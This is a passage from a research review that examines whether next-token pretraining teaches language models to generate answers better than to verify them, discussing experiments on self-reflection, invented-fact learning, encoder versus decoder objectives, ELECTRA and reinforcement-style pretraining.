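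They therefore also had another model, DeepSeek-V3, detect when a checkpoint explicitly named an error. In a check against human labels, DeepSeek-V3 was rarely wrong when it reported such a case, but it missed 24% to 39% of them. On every dataset, explicit naming became more common as training compute increased. For the models' own errors, it correlated with compute much more strongly than successful correction did on most datasets. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that detecting a mistake is easier than fixing it.

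But every item in these datasets contains a mistake, so a model that always objected would have a perfect rate of explicit reflection. People who write "Wait," usually go on to object to something, so a model could pick up this habit by learning to predict text, without any judgement. The measure lacks a false-alarm rate, which would require testing how often the model objects when "Wait," follows correct reasoning.

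A further experiment on GSM8K-Platinum gives better evidence. Shah and colleagues replaced "Wait," with "Wait, I made a mistake", or with nothing. Models corrected some planted errors even with no trigger, and did much better when told outright that there was a mistake. With "Wait," alone, accuracy closely followed

accuracy = e × A + (1 − e) × B,

where e is how often the model named an error, A is its accuracy when told of the mistake, and B is how often it reached the right answer without a trigger and without naming an error. For example, if e is 0.4, A is 0.5 and B is 0.1, accuracy is 26%. Once a model had raised an objection, then, it did about as well as if someone had told it about the mistake. Much of the difficulty lay in raising the objection.

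The models' implicit verdicts were worse. Shah and colleagues compared the probabilities of the right and wrong final answers after misleading reasoning, and the models consistently favoured the wrong one. Next-token prediction should teach this preference, since authors nearly always conclude what they have argued for. The preference weakened during pretraining and had almost vanished at some checkpoints of the largest model. Probabilities after a flawed argument are therefore a poor guide to whether a model can find the flaw, although, as the previous sections showed, they are quite reliable for single sentences.

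These results could partly reflect instructions or worked corrections in the training data. The names of all 40 checkpoints show that they come from the first stage of OLMo-2's pretraining, so special data from a later stage can't be responsible. But the paper describes the training text as "organic web datasets", which presumably include some forum threads and tutorials where people correct each other. Shah and colleagues leave the question of which texts teach models to reflect for future work. The results are therefore weaker evidence about whether models can learn to judge from uncorrected text, but learning from written corrections is still next-token prediction.

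### Checking without being asked

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, measured how often a base model reconsiders its work when nothing in the prompt suggests it. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so in about 0.6% of its solutions to 500 maths problems. A version fine-tuned on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in almost all of its solutions.

Even 0.6% may overstate how often the base model really checked anything. In the paper's example, the model attempts a problem about a sequence whose thirteenth term is 2016. Step 8 of its solution begins "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences", which counts as reflection, but the model then gives the first term as 2. The correct answer is 504 (the sequence runs 504, 588, 686, 784 and so on).

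The rate rose to 18.6% when Zhu and colleagues gave the base model the fine-tuned model's reasoning up to the point where that model had written "wait". They take this as evidence that pretraining had already created a hidden ability. But the base model could also be imitating the fine-tuned model's chatty, hesitant style ("Okay, so I need to…"), in which "wait" is a likely next word whether or not the reasoning contains a mistake. The measure counts all reflection, including pointless doubts.

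Zhu and colleagues also compared the base model's hidden states just before it reflected with its states at the same punctuation marks or words elsewhere. The two groups formed clearly separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot. However, a network computes its next token from these states, so states that lead to "wait" have to differ somehow from states that don't. The clusters distinguish moments when the model is about to express doubt from other moments. Ye and colleagues' probe is much better evidence of an error signal, because its labels recorded whether a step was actually premature.

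Zhu and colleagues could still use the difference between the two clusters to push a model's internal state towards or away from reflection as it wrote, and this worked in both the base and the fine-tuned model. More reflection raised accuracy by up to 12% on their benchmarks, and less reflection shortened the output by more than 32% without much loss of accuracy. Some of the improvement in accuracy may come from writing more, since a longer solution lets a model do more computation.

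Those who argue from the training objective are right that base models seldom check their work unprompted, but this is weak evidence that they can't. The loss rewards a model for expressing doubt roughly as often as authors do, and authors mostly delete their false starts. A model that predicted finished text well would therefore keep writing even if it were excellent at detecting its own errors.

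## Whether models learn to verify facts before they can state them

Facts allow a more direct test than maths problems of whether next-token prediction teaches production better than judgement, because an experimenter can control exactly which sentences a model learns a fact from. In *The Future of Facts*, Tim Davidson, Anja Surina and Caglar Gulcehre trained models on plain statements of invented facts, with no questions, verdicts or corrections. They tracked when the models could answer questions about the facts and when they could tell right answers from wrong ones. If next-token prediction does teach production better, the models should learn to answer first.

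### One invented fact and three tests

The researchers had a language model invent 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One of them is that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact came with ten paraphrases, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali". After every epoch, meaning one full pass through the 1,500 sentences, the researchers ran three tests:

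1. Answering. The model has to say what cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease.
2. Accepting. The model sees that question with the answer "Hoibalbali" and should call it correct.
3. Rejecting. The model sees a question about a real disease, such as malaria, with the answer "Hoibalbali" and should call it incorrect.

The researchers asked for each verdict twice, once as "is the answer correct?" and once as "is the answer incorrect?", so a model that always replies "True" gets only half of them right. The eight models were a small one (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

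The verification score depends on α, the share of proposed answers that are wrong:

score = (1 − α) × (share of right answers accepted) + α × (share of wrong answers rejected).

At α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, this is balanced accuracy. Davidson and colleagues then subtract the trivial judge's score, which is the larger of α and 1 − α. For example, a judge that accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 88% of wrong ones scores 0.84 at α = 0.5, or 0.34 after the subtraction. If only one proposed answer in ten is wrong, the same judge scores 0.81, which is 0.09 below a judge that accepts every answer.

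### Verdicts came first

In all eight models, verification improved before answering did. For a period, models judged answers well above chance but could produce almost none. The gap closed with more training in most models, and sooner in the larger ones, but it never closed in Phi-4 Mini. The training loss fell smoothly throughout and did not indicate when the gap opened or closed.

This result is the opposite of what the argument from the objective predicts. The loss rewarded the models for giving "Hoibalbali" a high probability after "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is", and never for calling an answer correct. The result also weakens the objection that written verdicts are too scarce for models to learn from, since the new training text contained no verdicts on the facts these models learned to judge.

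However, the models could already judge statements before they saw any of the invented facts. Davidson and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models so that poor question answering wouldn't confound the results. The models therefore applied a skill from earlier training to new facts, and we can't tell from this experiment whether next-token prediction alone would have taught them that skill.

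The training format may also have favoured verification. To keep the models from forgetting how to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues presented every training sentence as a message from the user and left the model's own turn empty. The accepting test also puts both names in the user's message, but the answering test requires the model to write "Hoibalbali" in its own turn, where the name had never appeared during training. They also tried putting the sentences in the model's turn, as replies to questions, but report that this didn't work well.

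A bigger problem is that the wrong answers were easy to reject. The rejection test in the paper's appendix requires no knowledge of the invented facts, because a model that knows how doctors treat malaria can reject "Hoibalbali" without having seen any of the training sentences. The model's accuracy on this test therefore stayed close to where it started, and nearly all the improvement in verification came from accepting more right answers. Answering the question requires the exact name, but a model could improve at verification by accepting any pair of invented names that looked familiar, without having learned which cure goes with which disease.

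A harder test would present the cure for one invented disease as the cure for another. Davidson and colleagues avoided pairing invented drugs and diseases at random because such questions have no well-defined answer. That is a fair reason, since the training text doesn't include the claim that Hoibalbali cures only one disease, but they could have used facts that allow only one answer, such as the capital of an invented country.

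### Verdicts lasted longer

The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' scores for answering questions about the invented facts collapsed, while their scores for verifying those facts fell more slowly and levelled off much higher. Verification scores levelled off higher in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts.

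During this phase, the loss on the original sentences rose as the answers disappeared, but verification stayed fairly stable. So a model's probability for a statement can fall a long way before the model stops accepting it as true, which is more evidence that implicit and explicit verdicts can differ.

### Accepting both the old and the new answer

In the last phase, the researchers rewrote all ten paraphrases of a fact with a new answer and continued training on those alone. When asked for the fact, the models then gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked to judge whether each answer was correct, they accepted both, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state.

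The next-token loss explains this well. Suppose the new cure is called Marvexil. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Model's response | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "Hoibalbali" | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Answers "Marvexil" | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Calls "Hoibalbali" correct | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Calls "Marvexil" correct | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The two answers are alternatives for the same position in a text, so raising the probability of "Marvexil" lowers that of "Hoibalbali". The two verdicts reply to different questions, so a model can give "correct" a high probability in both cases, and no sentence in the training text lowers either probability.

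This result supports at least one part of the argument from the objective, the claim that nothing in the loss makes a model's verdicts agree with its answers. Plain statements teach a model what to accept, but only a denial such as "Hoibalbali does not cure Axzazari" would directly teach it what to reject. Davidson and colleagues point out that real text rarely retracts an old fact when it reports a new one. The obvious way to test this explanation would be to add such retractions to the training text, but they don't report doing so.

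Accepting both answers isn't always a mistake. A disease can have two cures, and in the example sentence Hoibalbali is "a cure", not "the cure". For facts that change over time, *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) argues that a model should keep both the old and the new version, and give the new one when someone asks for the latest. A model would be wrong to accept two people as a country's *current* prime minister, but it would lose some history if it forgot the earlier one.

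Other work also found that answers mostly switch after an update. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) compared four ways of updating single facts in a small Qwen model. With every method, the model gave the outdated answer less than 10% of the time. The comparison measured only what the model produced, so it isn't evidence for or against the finding about verdicts.

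Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the US. They asked the models whether a song had held a given rank in a given week. The wrong songs were either random songs from the top ten or songs that had held the same rank a few weeks earlier or later. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were worse at rejecting songs from nearby weeks than random songs, especially when the songs were one week away. In the paper's regression, the odds that GPT-5.4 would reject a song from a nearby week were about 42% lower than for a random song. If it rejected 80% of the random songs, it would reject about 70% of the songs from nearby weeks.

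This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because nobody changed a fact. Last week's number four song is still the right answer for last week, and a model that accepts it for this week may just have the dates slightly wrong. Any judge would find such a song harder to reject.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues tested whether commercial models also verify facts before they can state them. They used how much people write about a subject as a stand-in for how often it appears in training data. Their questions covered events from 2002 to 2024 in three areas: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which get a lot of coverage; NBA basketball scores, which get less; and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, which get hardly any. They created wrong answers close to the right ones by changing index values by up to 2%, basketball scores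 by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five lottery numbers.

They describe three stages. With very little coverage, models can neither state nor verify a fact. With more, they can verify it but not state it, and with a lot they can do both. Recent events tended to be at a later stage than older ones. The share index reached the last stage earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it.

The table gives average percentages across all three areas, with the models set to a low level of reasoning. The published gap is balanced accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered correctly. Youden's J is the percentage of right answers accepted plus the percentage of wrong answers rejected, minus 100.

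| Model | Answered correctly | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Published gap | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 28 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 54 | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0 | 49 | 29 | 39 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 | 18 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 | 20 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 | 31 | 34 |

A model that either knows a fact completely or doesn't know it at all would answer and judge correctly when it knows the fact, and guess its verdict when it doesn't. Its Youden's J would equal the share of facts it knows, even if its guesses leaned towards "yes". In five of the six models, J is within five points of the share of questions answered correctly. On average, then, these models judge about as well as a model that either knows or guesses, and there is no sign that they can verify many facts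 that they can't state.

The published gaps are large mainly because a guess is much more likely to be right for a verdict than for an answer. A model that either knows a fact or guesses would have a gap of (1 − g)/2. That is 27.5 points for g = 0.45 and 17.5 for g = 0.65, close to the published gaps of 28 for GPT-5.4 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper reports that distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, widens the gap, but any model that knows fewer facts will have a wider gap by this measure. GPT-5.4 nano has the widest gap, although it judged worse than a coin flip.

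Refusals also widen the gap. GPT-5.4 models often declined to give lottery numbers, which counted as a failure to answer, but no model declined to give a verdict. Some verdicts relied more on guesses about the test than on knowledge of the lottery draw. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one set of numbers from 2002 because it reasoned that statements in such prompts are often accurate. In another case, it reasoned that the numbers were probably made up to test whether it would hallucinate.

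An average can hide a lead in the middle stage. GPT-5.4's J is almost equal to its answering score overall, but it was higher on NBA games from 2013. The model gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, so its J was 68. If Alice proposes the right score and Bob a wrong one, the model accepts only Alice's 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time, assuming that the two verdicts are independent. This is the best evidence for the middle stage in a commercial model, but it rests on 50 games, and J's 18-point lead over the answering score is a little less than two standard errors if the three rates are independent. Since the two are almost equal overall, J must be below the answering score on some other questions.

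Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium didn't help much. Its answers barely changed. It accepted more right answers (91%, up from 71%) but rejected fewer wrong ones (43%, down from 54%).

### Recognition and recall

The simplest explanation for why verdicts come first is that recognising something takes less information than recalling it. A yes-or-no verdict needs at most one bit, the information in a coin flip, while picking the right cure out of 1,000 possibilities takes about ten bits. Davidson and colleagues mention this explanation and compare it with the psychology of memory, where researchers have long studied why people recognise names they can't recall.

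For example, training might raise the probability of "Hoibalbali" after the question from one in a billion to 5%, while "penicillin" remains at 10%. The model's most likely answer is still "penicillin", but to accept "Hoibalbali" it only has to detect that the word is much more probable here than an unfamiliar word would normally be. The training on unrelated facts could similarly weaken the link between the two names enough to prevent recall but not recognition.

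On this view, models use the same stored link to verify a fact and to state it, and they can verify it first because a weaker link is enough. That order still counts against the prediction that models learn to produce before they learn to judge. But if models verify first because verifying is the easier test, the order gives no reason to think that next-token prediction is particularly good at teaching judgement.

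Two other studies find that models can recognize facts they can't recall. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), small models that could almost never name a book's author or a company's founder still tended to give the right name a higher probability than a random wrong one. Their accuracy on this comparison was at least 50% in every category, but guessing would also score 50%, so that minimum is weak evidence by itself.

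*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examines questions where the right first token was not among the model's leading candidates. When given that token, the model continued more confidently than when given a wrong first token that suited the same type of answer and was equally probable beforehand. The model was therefore responding to something beyond how plausible the opening looked. Yet it could rarely use this to find the answer. Searching through possible first characters helped little, because the model ranked its own wrong start above the right one.

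A model can recognise the right answer when the alternative is a wrong answer someone else chose, but fail to recognise it when the alternative is its own mistake. This limits how much a model can improve its factual answers by checking them.

### Do facts differ from other tasks?

Davidson and colleagues sort generation–verification gaps into three classes. Factual gaps concern recalling and recognising facts. Computational gaps concern problems, such as colouring a network, where checking a solution takes less work than finding one. Aesthetic gaps concern quality, as when someone can tell that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant but couldn't write it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the generative AI paradox experiments, in which models produced better than they judged, tested a different class of task, in which case the two sets of findings needn't conflict. They leave open why models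 are better at producing on some tasks and better at judging on others.

This is plausible for some of the paradox experiments. A model that picks the accurate summary of an article is given the article, so it has to compare texts closely but doesn't need to have stored the facts. But trivia belongs to the factual class, and Oh and colleagues found that GPT-4 often misjudged other models' answers to trivia questions it had answered correctly itself. A model that simply knew or guessed would have judged all of these answers correctly. The class of task can't explain these errors, though GPT-4's age and the terse prompt may explain some of them.

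Another difficulty is that Song and colleagues found that base models gained almost nothing from filtering their own answers to trivia-style questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the facts had appeared often enough in training for answering and verifying to converge. But the three larger Qwen-2 models answered only 14%, 29% and 41% of the questions correctly, so they can't have learned most of the facts well. This explanation would work only if nearly every fact were either fully learned or hardly learned at all.

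The two studies also measured different things, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers. Filtering a model's own answers helps only when some are right and some are wrong, which is seldom the case when the model has learned a fact either fully or not at all.

The difficulty of rejecting the wrong answers explains the conflicting results better than the type of task does. In the trivia test of Jiang and colleagues, using answers to unrelated questions as the wrong candidates was enough to make models much better at judging answers than at producing them. The experiment with the clearest lead for verification included a wrong answer of much the same kind, "Hoibalbali" as a cure for malaria. When the wrong answers are basketball scores a few points off and index values within 2% of the truth, most of that lead disappears after correcting for guessing.

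## Whether a different training objective changes the balance

The argument from the objective is that the next-token loss teaches models to produce text but not to evaluate it. The most direct test would change only the loss and see whether the model gets better at judging relative to producing. Several experiments come close, but each also changes something else or measures something other than judgement.

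### Models trained to fill gaps

Jiang and colleagues suspected that next-token pretraining partly explained why their models were so unreliable at choosing among their own answers. They repeated the experiment on Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, two Google models with 11 and 20 billion parameters. Both learned mainly by restoring stretches of text that had been removed, using the words on either side.

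The table shows the gap between choosing and producing alongside the largest gap in favour of choosing among the 14 next-token models. Gaps are in percentage points, except for MT-Bench, where they are in marks out of 10.

| Task | Flan-T5-XXL | Flan-UL2 | Best next-token model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.3 | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| TriviaQA | +5.8 | +4.2 | +3.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +6.0 | +4.8 | +2.1 |
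| MT-Bench | −0.06 | +0.16 | +0.19 |

The two models gained an average of 5.0 points on TriviaQA and 5.4 on TruthfulQA, more than any next-token model did. They were unremarkable on maths and open-ended requests.

Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the Flan models differ from the others in more than their loss. They trained on different data. They have an encoder, which reads the whole prompt in both directions, so the representation of the first candidate answer can take the fourth into account. They also had heavy instruction tuning, which included many classification tasks. Instruction tuning didn't help the LLaMA-2 Chat models to choose, which counts somewhat against that last explanation, but their tuning data was different. The experiment didn't include the obvious control, a next-token model tuned on the same Flan tasks.

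The advantage also shrinks when the models compared are equally good at answering. Flan-UL2 wrote the right trivia answer 52.7% of the time and chose a right one from its four answers 56.9% of the time. For LLaMA-2 70B, a next-token base model, the figures were 53.2% and 56.4%, so Flan-UL2 gained one point more. The gap is larger on TruthfulQA, where Flan-UL2 went from 31.3% to 36.1% and LLaMA-2 70B from 28.9% to 29.4%. A model can also gain more from equally good judgement when its four answers vary more, and the paper doesn't report how varied the answers were.

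A more basic problem with using these models as a test is that the gap-filling loss is also the negative log-probability of the tokens that occurred, and it doesn't compare them with any standard of correctness either. T5 generates the missing stretches one token at a time, and one of the tasks in UL2's training mixture is to continue a text. The first two premises of the argument therefore apply to gap filling as much as to next-token prediction. If gap filling produces better judges, the reason can't be that its loss rewards judging.

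### Encoders and decoders trained on the same text

In *SEQ VS SEQ*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed most of the confounds by training pairs of models on the same text, with the same number of layers and the same training recipe. One model in each pair is a decoder, the usual design for a language model, which reads from left to right and predicts the next token. The other is an encoder, which reads in both directions and predicts hidden tokens. The encoders trained with 30% of the tokens hidden for most of the run and 15% at the end. Five of the six pairs trained on about two trillion tokens, and the largest pair, with one billion parameters, trained on a third as many.

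The classification task in the table is MNLI, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The other score is an average over ten tasks that the paper calls generative. All scores are percentages.

| Parameters | Encoder, MNLI | Decoder, MNLI | Encoder, generative | Decoder, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
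| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

Encoders were better at MNLI at every size. The 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2%, compared with 88.2% for the 400-million-parameter decoder. Decoders were better on the generative average, and their lead grew from 1.3 points to 8.3.

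Most of the ten "generative" tasks are multiple-choice, and the standard software scores them by comparing the probabilities of the options, so they test implicit verdicts. The results are therefore weaker support than they first appear for the argument that next-token models are ahead at producing and behind at judging. In HellaSwag, for example, a model picks the most sensible of four continuations of a passage. The largest decoder got 62.9% right and the largest encoder 52.3%, so the next-token model judged better on this test, although the encoders had to use an improvised method, with three hidden tokens at the end of the text. The decoder was also far ahead on TriviaQA, where models do have to write the answer, with 29.3% against 7.6%.

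Weller and colleagues then took the finished models and continued training each on the other's objective, using 50 billion tokens for most model sizes. This didn't close the gap on MNLI, where the largest decoder fell from 89.9% to 89.0%, compared with the encoder's 91.8%. On retrieval, which means finding the passages that answer a query, the same decoder rose from 41.7 to 43.2, almost matching the encoder's 43.4. The largest encoder, after training on the decoder's objective, rose only from 50.7% to 52.2% on the generative average, compared with the decoder's 59.0%. Fifty billion tokens is about a fortieth of the original training, so the experiment shows that a short period of training on a new objective can't undo the effects of much longer training on the original one.

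One comparison of the largest models addresses the question more directly. The encoder that had switched to next-token prediction scored 37.0% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and the ordinary decoder scored 27.0%. On GSM8K, where a model has to write out a solution, the former encoder scored 18.9% and the ordinary decoder 32.0%. Both models ended up as next-token predictors, but the one first trained to predict hidden tokens was better at choosing answers and worse at writing out solutions. The balance did shift, but this is only one pair of models, and 27% is so close to the guessing score of 25% that the ordinary decoder may have failed to cope with the multiple-choice format.

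*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025), a parallel study, found, however, that starting with next-token prediction and then switching to predicting hidden tokens was better in nearly all cases. The study used only 100 billion tokens. Weller and colleagues suspect that next-token prediction had an advantage at that scale because it trains the model on every token rather than only on the hidden ones.

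### Classification after fine-tuning

Before testing each model on MNLI, the researchers fine-tuned it on a large set of labelled sentence pairs. They tried up to 160 combinations of settings per model and task, and reported the best result. The scores therefore measure how useful a model's internal representations are to someone who already has the right verdicts and can train on them, not how well pretraining taught the model to judge. A model could score very well and still give a useless verdict when simply asked for one, much as Ye and colleagues' models contained a signal of their mistakes but continued anyway.

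MNLI's sentence pairs also come from people, so it doesn't test whether a model can spot its own mistakes. It would be hard to test an encoder this way, because it writes so poorly that a judge could reject nearly all of its text and be right.

Even as a measure of representations, the effect is small. Next-token prediction lowered MNLI scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points, and a decoder that had learned only to predict the next token still reached almost 90% once it had labelled examples to train on.

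The paired models differ in reading direction as well as in their loss, which further confounds the comparison. A decoder processes the first sentence of an MNLI pair without access to the second, while an encoder can use each sentence to interpret the other.

### Why hidden tokens help a classifier

In *Look Ahead or Look Around?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for the encoders' advantage that doesn't depend on training rewarding judgement. In next-token prediction, the network has only one word to predict from each context. When training hides words at random, the network may have to predict any of several hidden words from the same visible ones, so two texts of the same kind have more chances to share a target. Shared targets push the network to represent the two texts similarly, which helps a simple classifier separate one kind from another.

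They make this precise with a table that records how often each context occurs with each target. The singular values of the table are numbers that, beyond the largest few, are smaller when the texts are better connected. The paper's upper limit on classification error grows with the fourth powers of those the network has no room to represent. In a toy dataset, the relevant singular values are 1 for next-token prediction and

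√[(1 − ρ) / (ρ(s − 1))]

for hidden tokens, where s is the length of each text and ρ is the share of tokens hidden. With ten-token texts and 30% hidden, this gives 0.51. Its fourth power is 0.07, compared with 1 for next-token prediction.

The theorem compares upper limits on error rather than actual errors, replaces the usual loss with a simpler one, and assumes a linear classifier on a frozen network. However, an experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the idea. They changed next-token prediction so that the model had to predict one of the next two tokens, chosen at random. After fine-tuning, the average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI, rose from 74.1 to 76.0. The new objective still trains the model only to predict later tokens, so at least part of the encoders' advantage in classification seems to come from more varied targets.

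The same paper explains why models trained on hidden tokens write badly. They always train with a fixed share of the text hidden, so they do poorly when they have to continue from only a few words. Varying the hidden share between 15% and 30% improved their predictions of new text, reducing perplexity (lower is better) to 45.1, from 59.6 with 15% hidden and 50.2 with 30% hidden. This weakness comes from a mismatch between training and use, and it would exist whether or not the models could judge.

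### An objective that trains verdicts

One well-known objective trains a model to judge tokens. In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained two networks together. A small generator fills in hidden tokens, as an encoder does, and gets some of them wrong. The main network, the discriminator, then reads the completed text and labels every token as original or replaced. If the generator guesses the writer's own word, the correct label is "original".

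For a text with tokens x₁ … xₙ, the discriminator's loss is

L = −Σ_original log D(xₜ) − Σ_replaced log(1 − D(xₜ)),

where D(xₜ) is its probability that token t is original. The full objective adds the generator's own loss and multiplies the discriminator's by 50.

Suppose the original sentence is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and training hides "capital" and "Canberra". The generator fills the gaps with "capital" and "Sydney". The discriminator's loss, using invented probabilities, is as follows.

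| Token shown | Correct label | Probability of "original" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | Original | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| capital | Original | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| of | Original | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Australia | Original | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| is | Original | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Sydney | Replaced | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Most of the loss comes from "Sydney". It explicitly penalises the model for failing to reject a plausible wrong word already in the text, a penalty that next-token prediction lacks. The generator's replacements are also close to hard negatives, because they fit the context.

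But the verdict is about what the writer wrote, and so it still depends on frequencies. Suppose a share p of writers would use a certain word at this point, the generator guesses it with probability g, and training hides 15% of tokens. If the rest of the sentence is intact, the odds that the word is original are

p(0.85 + 0.15g) / [0.15g(1 − p)].

If 30% of writers call Sydney Australia's capital and the generator matches that frequency, a perfect discriminator gives "Sydney" a 90% chance of being original. If only 1% of writers make the mistake but the generator still makes it 30% of the time, the chance falls to 17%. The discriminator learns to catch errors that the generator makes more often than people do and to accept errors that people make often.

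At the size of BERT, the best-known early encoder, and with the same data and computation, ELECTRA scored 85.0 on GLUE, compared with BERT's 82.2. Clark and colleagues also ran controls to find the source of the gain. When they computed the discriminator's loss only on the 15% of tokens hidden during training, the score dropped to 82.4. A model trained to predict the original word at every position, with no verdicts, reached 84.3. So most of the improvement came from learning from every token, and verdicts account for perhaps 0.7 points. All of these scores come after fine-tuning.

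The discriminator can't write text unless another model proposes the words. It gives each token in a finished text one number, and the numbers it would give to "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Perth" in the same place needn't add up to one, so they don't form a distribution to draw a word from. Because the discriminator doesn't produce anything, ELECTRA can't show how a reward for judging changes the balance between judging and producing.

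### Rewards added late in pretraining

More recent methods keep a model that writes and add reinforcement learning before post-training. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, have the model write some reasoning before it predicts a token. The reward for the reasoning is

r = log p(next token | text so far, reasoning) − log p̄(next token | text so far),

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't see the reasoning. If a thought about where Australia's parliament sits raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.40 to 0.80, it earns log 2, or 0.69.

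This is still a measure of prediction. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the amount by which the reasoning reduces the next-token loss. They compare their method with an earlier one, reinforcement pre-training, which gives a reward of 1 if the model's predicted token matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. That reward also measures prediction, though it looks more like a mark for a right or wrong answer.

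The method improves the model's answers. Qwen3-1.7B, a small base model, averaged 30.3% on a set of maths and science tests. It reached 36.0% with the new reward and 30.9% with continued ordinary pretraining on the same tokens. After identical post-training, the model trained with the new reward still scored higher, 42.5% against 39.9%. The method could plausibly improve judgement too, since a thought that identifies an error would be rewarded whenever the text goes on to correct that error. But the paper doesn't test whether the model can tell right answers from wrong ones when someone else has written them.

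The other method, PretrainRL, does use a standard of correctness. Liu and colleagues start from a set of recorded facts and collect the false answers to which the model gives the highest probability. They then train it on pairs of a true answer w and a false answer l with the loss

−log σ(β[log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))]) + λ × (next-token loss),

where p₀ is the model before this training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β and λ are weights. The first term depends only on how the two answers have moved relative to each other. Suppose "Canberra" falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and "Sydney" falls from 0.30 to 0.01. With β at 0.1, as in the experiments, the first term drops from 0.69 to 0.57, although the model has become less likely to give the right answer.

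This seems to have happened in practice. The table gives results for the base version of Qwen3-4B on two sets of facts. Accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly. The ranking score is 100 if the right answer always comes first among the model's top 50 candidates and 50 if it always comes second.

| Training | PopQA, accuracy | PopQA, ranking | Wikidata, accuracy | Wikidata, ranking |
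|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 15.2 | 20.7 | 31.5 |
| Comparison of answers only | 9.7 | 11.0 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| Next-token loss only | 30.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 45.9 |
| Both | 37.7 | 40.5 | 46.2 | 54.1 |

Training on the comparison alone made the model worse on PopQA and better on the Wikidata set, while adding the comparison to the next-token loss improved results on both. The ranking score, which measures implicit verdicts, rose and fell with accuracy, as expected when both come from the same probabilities. The paper does not test explicit verdicts, because the dataset specifies which answer is true and the model is never asked to judge. The models were also trained on facts from the same datasets as the test, so the scores largely reflect how well the models memorised those facts.

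The objectives come apart most clearly when a writer is wrong. Suppose someone has written that the capital of Australia is Sydney.

| Objective | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | A high probability for "Sydney", given the words before it |
| Filling gaps | A high probability for "Sydney", given the words on both sides |
| ELECTRA | Labelling "Sydney" as original |
| RLP | Reasoning that makes "Sydney" likelier |
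| PretrainRL, comparison term | Preferring "Canberra", whatever the writer said |

Only the last includes a judgement of correctness. Both reinforcement methods also start from models that had finished most or all of their ordinary pretraining. If the results of Weller and colleagues are a guide, introducing an objective that late may have less effect than using it from the start.

### What a decisive test would need

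A proper experiment would train several models from scratch with the same design, data, number of tokens and reading direction. All of them would need to write, so all would keep the next-token loss. They would differ only in what they trained on in addition:

| Addition to the next-token loss | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The baseline |
| Predicting the word after next | The effect of extra training signal without any verdicts |
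| Labelling words as original or replaced | The effect of verdicts about what the writer wrote |
| Labelling statements as true or false | The effect of verdicts on correctness |

ELECTRA's controls show why the second model is needed. Without it, one could easily mistake the effect of more feedback per text for the effect of learning to judge. If the third and fourth models judged better than the first two, the missing reward for verdicts would be a good explanation for poor judgement. If only the fourth judged better, the problem would be what the corpus reveals about truth rather than a lack of practice at judging.

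Training a second set of models on a corpus without marked homework, corrections and reviews would be worthwhile, because the next-token loss already rewards models for predicting the verdicts in those texts.

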